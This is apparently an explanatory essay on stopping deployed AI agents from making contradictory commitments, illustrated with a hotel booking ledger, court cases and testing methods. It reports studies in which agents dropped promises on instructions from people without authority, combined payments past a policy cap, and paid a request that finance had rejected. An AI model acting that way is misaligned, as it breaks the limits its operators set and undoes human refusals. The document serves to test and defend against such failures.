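Suppose the hotel promises Ana a room for $150 but may withdraw by paying her $60. If another guest then offers $400, the hotel will withdraw, because the extra $250 exceeds the penalty. But if an equivalent room elsewhere costs Ana $220, she is $70 worse off and the $60 doesn't cover it. The low penalty also encourages poor decisions. If the other guest offered only $215, the hotel would still withdraw, because the extra $65 exceeds the penalty, even though Ana would lose $70. With a penalty of $70, the hotel would withdraw only if it gained more than she lost.

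When either side must pay a penalty to withdraw, each may wait for the other to do it first. If Ana finds a cheaper room but expects the hotel to withdraw soon, she has a reason to say nothing and collect $60 instead of paying it. Sandholm and Lesser found that even with this behaviour, such contracts can leave both sides better off than contracts that nobody can leave, and can make some deals possible that neither side would otherwise accept.

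A hotel with many instances could store the withdrawal price with each promise in the ledger, so that when two promises conflict, software can find which costs less to withdraw. The offer the guest reads has to state this price, because the hotel can't add a right to withdraw after making the promise. The price should also be high enough to cover a room elsewhere at short notice.

### Who can release the hotel from a promise

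Ben can also solve the problem by telling the hotel that he no longer needs the room. But the hotel has to be sure that the message comes from someone entitled to give up his claim. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call this entitlement "standing". Under their creditor rule, only three kinds of people have it: the person to whom the agent owes the promise, someone that person has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. A manager can't release an agent's promise to a junior colleague on rank alone.

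An agent can mishandle the release of a promise in two ways. It can drop the promise because someone without standing told it to, which is an unauthorised release, or carry out the promise after the creditor has released it, which is an override. A test has to measure both errors, because an agent that never drops a promise avoids the first and an agent that always drops promises avoids the second.

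Wei and colleagues simulated a team's chat channel. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a meeting room when the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later, someone cancels the request. The researchers varied who spoke, how they phrased it and how much unrelated conversation followed. They tested six models on 1,080 episodes.

Smaller models tended to override cancellations. After the creditor directly cancelled a promise, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out 69% of the time, typically a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation. Larger models tended to obey whoever had spoken. Without a policy on who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise after a colleague's direct instruction in 83% of runs and after a manager's in all runs. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models followed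 the colleague's instruction in at least 67% of runs.

Stating the creditor rule in a paragraph of policy corrected most of the larger models' unauthorised releases, but it did not correct the smaller models' overrides. Telling the model whom it owed the promise to made overrides more common in three of the four models, because the note still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it.

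The researchers then had five models keep a ledger of each promise's status and who had changed it. For Qwen3.5-9B, overrides fell from 67% to 6% of the promises that the creditor or a delegate had released. But unauthorised releases rose from 9% to 67%, after subtracting the rate at which the model dropped promises nobody had cancelled. The model had recorded releases from people without standing and then acted on them. Combining the ledger with the policy worked best. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both and 49% with the policy alone, although Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 44% to 48%.

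The hotel's ledger can apply the creditor rule with ordinary software. If Carla's husband asks to cancel her booking from his own account, the ledger should reject the release unless she has named him as someone who can cancel. His instance can offer to ask her. If Carla cancels in one chat, the ledger changes the status to "released", and an instance in another chat can't charge her for the room.

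The same ledger needs a separate status for promises the hotel breaks. When the manager gives Ben's room to Ana, Ben hasn't released the hotel from its promise, and it still owes him a remedy. If the manager could mark the promise to Ben "released", the next instance Ben contacted might tell him the hotel owes him nothing.

### Who bears the loss

When a guest does not accept the hotel's remedy, a court may have to decide what the hotel owes. In Moffatt's case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal aimed to put him in the position he would have been in without the chatbot's false statement. He had paid $1,630.36 for flights that would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement fare, so the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada asked to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as goodwill. The tribunal refused because Moffatt said he had not accepted the coupon and the airline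 had no evidence that he had. Similarly, a guest credit that Ben turns down may not reduce what the hotel owes.

The amount depends on the legal ground. If Ben sued for misrepresentation, his loss would be $80, the difference between his $220 room and the $140 room he turned down. If a court treated the offer as a contract, it would normally aim to put him where he would have been had the hotel kept its promise. He would have paid $150, so his loss would be $70.

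A German court has since reached a similar conclusion on responsibility. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for commercial misrepresentations by its website chatbot, rejecting the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

By contrast, a Chinese court declined to enforce a chatbot's promise. The chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus, then promised 100,000 yuan if its answer proved incorrect and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to City News Service, the court held that an AI lacks the legal capacity to express an intention, so its output was not a binding offer. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports two other grounds: the user had shown no harm, and nobody had authorised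 the AI to make binding promises. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Gowling WLG notes that the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

The hotel would be unwise to rely much on the Hangzhou case, which concerned a developer whose chatbot had invented an absurd penalty for its own mistake. The hotel gives its agent tools for selling rooms and invites guests to use the agent, and a guest who has lost a room can show harm.

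Many legal systems also recognise apparent authority, which can bind a business to a promise its representative had no permission to make, if the business led the customer to reasonably believe the representative had permission. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the idea to a shop whose chatbot, without permission to give discounts, issued a customer a code for 80% off. The customer placed a large order and paid a deposit. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code wasn't valid. This settled the matter in practice but left open whether the shop had owed the discount. The answer would depend heavily on how reasonable the customer's belief was, and few people could expect 80% off a large order. A guest offered a room at the usual price, however, has every reason to believe the offer.

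An offer missing from the ledger could therefore still bind the hotel, because Ben can't see the ledger and has no reason to know that the instance skipped a step. The hotel should keep both the structured record and the exact text each guest received. If the two differ, a court is likely to start with what the guest read.

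## Testing a deployment for contradictory commitments

A hotel that has built a ledger and divided up its stock still has to test whether these protections work. To do this, it has to run many instances against the same stock, cause failures on purpose, and have a program check all the resulting promises together. Reading the transcripts isn't enough, because Ana's and Ben's chats each looked fine alone.

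### Writing the rules as checks

The program needs each invariant in a form it can evaluate.

| Rule | What the program checks |
| --- | --- |
| No more than 10 rooms for one night | The number of open promises and bookings never exceeds 10 |
| At most $100 in guest credits per guest | The sum of everything promised to one guest never exceeds $100 |
| Sole use of the meeting room | No other promise for that room overlaps the period |
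| One credit per reported fault | No fault number appears in two credits |
| Waivers only with permission | The manager's permission was in force when the ledger recorded the waiver |

These checks have to cover every moment of the test, because a conflict that ended when a guest failed to pay doesn't appear in the final bookings.

The ledger can't be the only evidence, because a promise that an instance never recorded won't be in it. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested an agent's tool calls by comparing the agent software's own ledger with a separate record kept at the system that carried out the actions. The hotel can compare its ledger with the bookings and card charges in outside systems in the same way. It should also save every message a simulated guest receives.

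### Running instances against each other

A test run could go like this:

1. Reset the stock to ten free rooms, no credits and an empty meeting room.
2. Start 30 instances, each with a simulated guest. Most guests want a room, a few open two chats about the same complaint, and two firms want the meeting room.
3. Hold the instances once they have looked up availability, then release them together.
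4. Inject faults while they work.
5. Record the start, finish and result of every operation, along with every message.
6. Run the checks, then repeat with different guests and faults.

The third step matters because dangerous overlaps rarely happen by chance. Suppose a badly built booking tool leaves a 50-millisecond gap between checking the count and reducing it, and two guests ask for the last room at random times within the same minute. The two gaps overlap in about 0.17% of runs. After 300 runs without staged timing, there is still a 61% chance that no run has triggered the fault.

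The hotel should also run the test with the protections switched off. If the program finds no overselling even then, the test is too gentle, and a clean result with the protections on is little evidence that they work.

| Fault to inject | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Delay the ledger's reply by 30 seconds | An instance offers a room that has since gone |
| Let the ledger store a hold, then drop its reply | A retry takes a second room |
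| Deliver one request twice | A guest gets two credits |
| Block all messages between London and Singapore | Both sites sell the last room |
| Pause an instance until its hold has lapsed | It charges a guest for someone else's room |
| Stop the software between recording and sending an offer | The hotel holds a room for a guest who never hears about it |
| Withdraw permission while an instance is writing | The instance promises an unauthorised waiver |

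Developers can already use tools for some of this. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that adds faults, such as delays and network errors, at tool calls and other boundaries and records them in the same trace as the agents' work. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools, so developers don't have to change the agent. It bases its mix of faults on incidents in 1,774 code repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The hotel needs all three types of fault it can inject (permanent, transient and intermittent), since one retry gets past a brief fault but not a lasting one.

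To find out what a fault changed, the hotel needs a comparable run without it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) pairs faulty and fault-free runs on the same input, in a set of 275 runs. A model's replies vary even without a fault, so a single pair is weak evidence and the hotel should repeat each pair several times.

Running thousands of trials with live model calls is expensive, so Xu captured 96 model responses beforehand and replayed them in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the fully protected version never carried out an action twice, while each of the simpler versions did so 117 times. Xu then switched off the step in which the software queries the outside system after a crash to find out what happened. This version still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash followed the action, it could not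 determine whether the action had happened. A test that counted only duplicates would have passed this version, even though a hotel using it couldn't have told Ana whether she had a room.

Replayed responses can't show how an instance reacts when the ledger rejects its offer, so the hotel still needs some live runs. The hotel also has to confirm that each fault took place. Xu's first trials of lost and delayed replies had no receipts showing which had occurred, so Xu had to run a second set with receipts. In that set, the protected version repeated no actions in 100 trials, while the simpler ones repeated 66.

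### Finding violations as cycles

A broken invariant shows that something went wrong, but not whether the database was at fault. A database can also violate its guarantee during a test without breaking any of the hotel's rules. In *Elle*, Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020) describe a checker that looks for such violations using only what clients sent to a database and got back.

To check serializability, Elle draws an arrow from one transaction to another whenever the first must come earlier in any one-at-a-time order that gives the same results:

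- **Write–write:** the second transaction's write came directly after the first's on the same record.
- **Write–read:** the second transaction read what the first wrote.
- **Read–write:** the first transaction read the record as it was just before the second changed it.

If the arrows form a loop, every transaction in it would have to come before itself, so no such order exists.

Suppose the ledger keeps a list of permission changes, whose only entry is "waivers allowed", and a list of waivers, which is empty. An instance promises a guest called Dana a waiver while the manager withdraws permission and an accounts program closes the list of waivers.

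| Transaction | What it reads | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T₁, Dana's instance | Permissions: "allowed" | "Dana" to the waivers |
| T₂, the manager | Nothing | "withdrawn" to the permissions |
| T₃, the accounts program | Permissions: "allowed, withdrawn" | "closed" to the waivers |

Afterwards, someone reads the waivers and gets "closed, Dana". T₁ must come before T₂, because it read the permissions without the withdrawal. T₂ must come before T₃, which read the withdrawal. T₃ must come before T₁, because Dana's waiver follows the closing entry. So

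T₁ → T₂ → T₃ → T₁,

and the history isn't serializable. Without the accounts program it would have been, since the instance could simply have gone first. With it, the hotel has closed its accounts on a list that leaves out a promise to Dana.

The kinds of arrow in a loop also show which guarantee failed. Snapshot isolation should have prevented this loop, because it has exactly one read–write arrow. The two $60 credits in separate records form a loop with two read–write arrows, which snapshot isolation allows.

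The example uses lists because, if each transaction adds a unique entry, one read shows the order of all the writes and which transaction made each one. If transactions overwrote a single value instead, a later read wouldn't reveal the earlier values. A ledger with a separate numbered record for every promise is already close to such a list.

Kingsbury and Alvaro tested four databases and found violations in all of them. TiDB claimed snapshot isolation but often violated it, even without injected faults. When two transactions conflicted, it ignored the conflict and automatically reapplied the losing transaction's writes. Switching that feature off revealed a second, undocumented retry mechanism, also on by default. In YugaByte DB, the violations appeared when the servers that manage the others crashed, paused or became unreachable. Both companies released fixes. These cases show why the hotel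 should test both with and without faults.

Elle is also fast enough for large tests. An older checker, which searches through possible orders of the transactions, often could not get past a few hundred transactions, because even 20 concurrent transactions have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Elle's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history, and it checked hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds.

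Elle can miss violations, though. Requests that time out leave gaps in the history, and the test should record their outcomes as unknown rather than failed. Elle also ignores searches by condition, such as "any free room on the fifth floor". A new booking can change the result of such a search without changing any record that the transaction read.

Khan's detectors do a similar job for whole agent operations. For each operation, they need the values and tools available when the agent read, what it wrote, and the times of the read and the write. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using one of the project's own regression tests. The hotel should likewise turn every contradiction it finds into a test that it runs before each release.

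### A cap that no component enforced

A serializable history can still break the hotel's rules. In *EAIR* (October 2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues tested a rule similar to the $100 cap. A simulated customer opened five tickets over 12 simulated days. Five service roles handled them in turn: support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each role could pay up to $20 once without approval, and a finance role reviewed larger requests. Company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter.

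The researchers tested ten models six times each. In 47 of the 60 runs, the agents' combined payments exceeded the cap, although every payment was within its agent's own limit. All ten models exceeded the cap at least twice. In half of the runs, the agents faced stronger pressure to meet performance targets, including warnings from a manager. They exceeded the cap in 26 of those 30 runs, compared with 21 of 30 under milder pressure.

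The tickets came one after another, and any agent could look up the earlier payments, so stale data caused none of this. In one run, three payments had already totaled $40. The billing agent read that total and paid $10, then the service recovery agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15. A strictly serializable database would have given each agent the same total it read here, and Elle would have found no loop.

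The cap existed only as a sentence in an employee handbook, which agents had to search for, and no software checked payments against it. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded $40 by any route, the agent that pushed the total past $40 already had the earlier total in its context. Agents in six of the 48 runs had searched the policy by then, and only one explicitly acknowledged the cap.

The setting encouraged overspending. Each lookup took an agent six simulated minutes, and its target for a ticket was six to ten minutes. Paying a customer enough automatically raised the satisfaction score. The customer hid earlier payments, and the software blocked agents from passing on payment history in messages. A hotel with weaker incentives to overspend might see fewer failures, but it probably has some of the same pressures, since many companies judge customer service by speed and satisfaction.

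Ma and colleagues then had one AI agent diagnose a failed run in which four roles had paid a total of $54.99, a second change the workflow and a third review the change. The approved repair moved the calculation of the total to the one place where all payments go out. Before paying, the software now adds the new credit to everything the customer has received that quarter, whichever role paid it. It also stops if the amount is negative or not a valid number, or if the customer, the quarter or the authority for the payment is missing. The ledger checks guest credits in much the same way.

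In 20 new runs after the repair, no total exceeded $40. All 20 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in only two of its six original runs, so the baseline failure rate for comparison is about a third, not 78%. A system that failed a third of the time would pass 20 runs in a row only about once in 3,300 attempts.

These runs leave three gaps for a hotel. The tickets still came one at a time, so the retest couldn't show whether two simultaneous payments might both pass the check. The reported measure of completed work for this workflow was also whether totals stayed within the cap, so it doesn't show whether customers with valid complaints still got paid. The automatic auditor reported other problems in nine of the 20 runs. In the recurring one, finance rejected a request and another role then paid it on its own authority. The total stayed under $40, but the rejection had no effect. A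 hotel guest could get around a manager's refusal the same way by opening a new chat, unless the ledger also records refusals.

### How many clean runs are enough

Twenty clean runs are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a contradiction occurs in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 20, this probability falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. A system that broke the cap in about one run in seven would still pass the test 5% of the time, so the hotel can't rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. Ma and colleagues, using a slightly more cautious method, put the upper limit at 16.1%.

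| Runs without a contradiction | Highest true rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same figures. It takes 299 clean runs to show that the rate is under 1%. If each run stands for one busy evening, a rate of 1% still means three or four bad evenings a year.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the hotel cares about. Three hundred repeats of one script test only that script. Staged overlaps make races more common than they would be on a normal evening, so the measured rate isn't a forecast, and it doesn't account for faults that nobody thought to inject. If the hotel fixes the cause of a contradiction, switches to a new model or changes the instructions, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested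 a different system.

This favours splitting the tests between scripted programs and live instances. Scripted programs can cheaply send the ledger thousands of competing requests, which makes a bound of 0.1% practical for the rules the ledger enforces. Live instances are slower and cost more, so the hotel can limit them to a few hundred runs that test behaviour only a model produces, such as promising a room without calling the tool.

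### What the logs have to contain

A checker can't find a contradiction if the evidence for it is missing. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Beyond Corrected Memory* (October 2026). They collected 450 pairs of agent runs that shared a duty, such as cancelling an order after its approval was revoked. In 398 pairs, human reviewers judged that one run had fulfilled the duty and the other had violated it. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence from each pair's records and later put it back.

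| Evidence | Hotel question it answers | Pairs that became identical without it | Pairs that differed again once restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipt | Did the withdrawal of waivers reach this instance? | 69 of 80 | 69 of 69 |
| Use | Did the promise depend on the old permission? | 65 of 79 | 63 of 65 |
| Authority | Could this person approve the exception? | 68 of 81 | 65 of 68 |
| Valid older version | Did the booking keep its original cancellation terms? | 57 of 76 | 55 of 57 |
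| Lasting repair | Was the corrected credit still in place at the deadline? | 69 of 82 | 69 of 69 |
| Total | | 328 of 398 | 321 of 328 |

If a fulfilled duty and a violated one leave identical records, any checker that gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong about one of them, and a more capable model wouldn't help. Only four of the 398 pairs were identical before the researchers removed anything. But they had built each pair around the kind of evidence they later removed, so 82% doesn't estimate how often ordinary logs are inadequate.

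Yu and colleagues allow three verdicts: violation, no violation and undetermined. If no cancellation appears in a log, either nobody cancelled or the log didn't cover the place where it happened, so the log must also record what it covers. When they removed a good deal of evidence from 180 logs, their own checker, CAVERT, reported "no violation" in 25 of the 76 cases where the right answer was "undetermined". The hotel's program should count undetermined cases separately, not as passes.

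CAVERT uses language models to work out relationships such as "this promise relied on that look-up", then applies fixed rules to them. It was right on 83.3% of 432 test records. When it was given the correct relationships and used the same rules, it was right 97.9% of the time. Having the hotel's software record these relationships as they arise is better than having a model reconstruct them later.

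### Log fields and production measures

For each promise, the hotel should be able to retrieve the following:

| Log field | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Promise number, guest, typed terms and exact text sent | What the hotel owes, and whether the text matches the record |
| Conversation, instance, and versions of the model and instructions | Whether a rollout caused the conflict |
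| Every record read, with its version and time | Whether the instance relied on a stale value |
| The particular facts that the promise depended on | Whether a later change mattered |
| Who gave permission, for what and until when | Whether the promise was authorised |
| Idempotency key and hold number | Whether two requests were really one |
| Start, finish and outcome of each ledger operation, including "unknown" | Whether a serial order exists |
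| When each message or notice reached its recipient | What the guest or instance could have known |
| Refusals, with the reason and who decided | Whether another instance later reversed them |
| Payment, expiry, release or withdrawal, and by whom | Whether the promise is still open |
| Which channels the log covered, and any gaps | Whether a missing entry means that nothing happened |

Logging can also slow a system and leave actions unresolved. Xu's fully protected version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the unprotected one. It also did not mark an action complete without stored evidence, so when Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials on each system ended unresolved. The hotel can reduce both problems by storing the promise, its terms and its permission in the same transaction, and the bulkier records a moment later. If those records don't arrive, the software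 should log a gap rather than make the guest wait.

Tests can't cover every situation, so the program that checks the test results for contradictions should also check each day's real promises. An agent that refuses every request never contradicts itself, so the hotel also has to measure how often its protections make the agent refuse requests it could have granted.

| Production measure | How to interpret it |
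| --- | --- |
| Broken invariants per 10,000 promises, by rule | The main result; count promises that lapsed before anyone noticed the conflict |
| Share of conflicts that guests reported first | A high share means the program is missing some |
| Promises in a sample of chats that have no ledger record | People should read the sample, since automatic detectors miss many promises |
| Undetermined cases | A rise suggests missing log fields |
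| Longest time between a withdrawn permission and the last promise that used it | This should stay within the ten-minute limit |
| Offers the ledger rejected, by reason | Many rejections for harmless changes mean a check is too broad |
| Guests refused a room on nights that ended with rooms empty | Allowances may have left stock at the wrong site |
| Requests taken during an outage, and how many guests were still waiting when the hotel confirmed | The sales that caution cost |
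| Delay that coordination added to each promise, as a median and for the slowest 1% | The median can look fine while a queue forms for the last room |
| Replies that an instance had to redraft after a failed check | Each one costs the guest a few seconds and the hotel some tokens |
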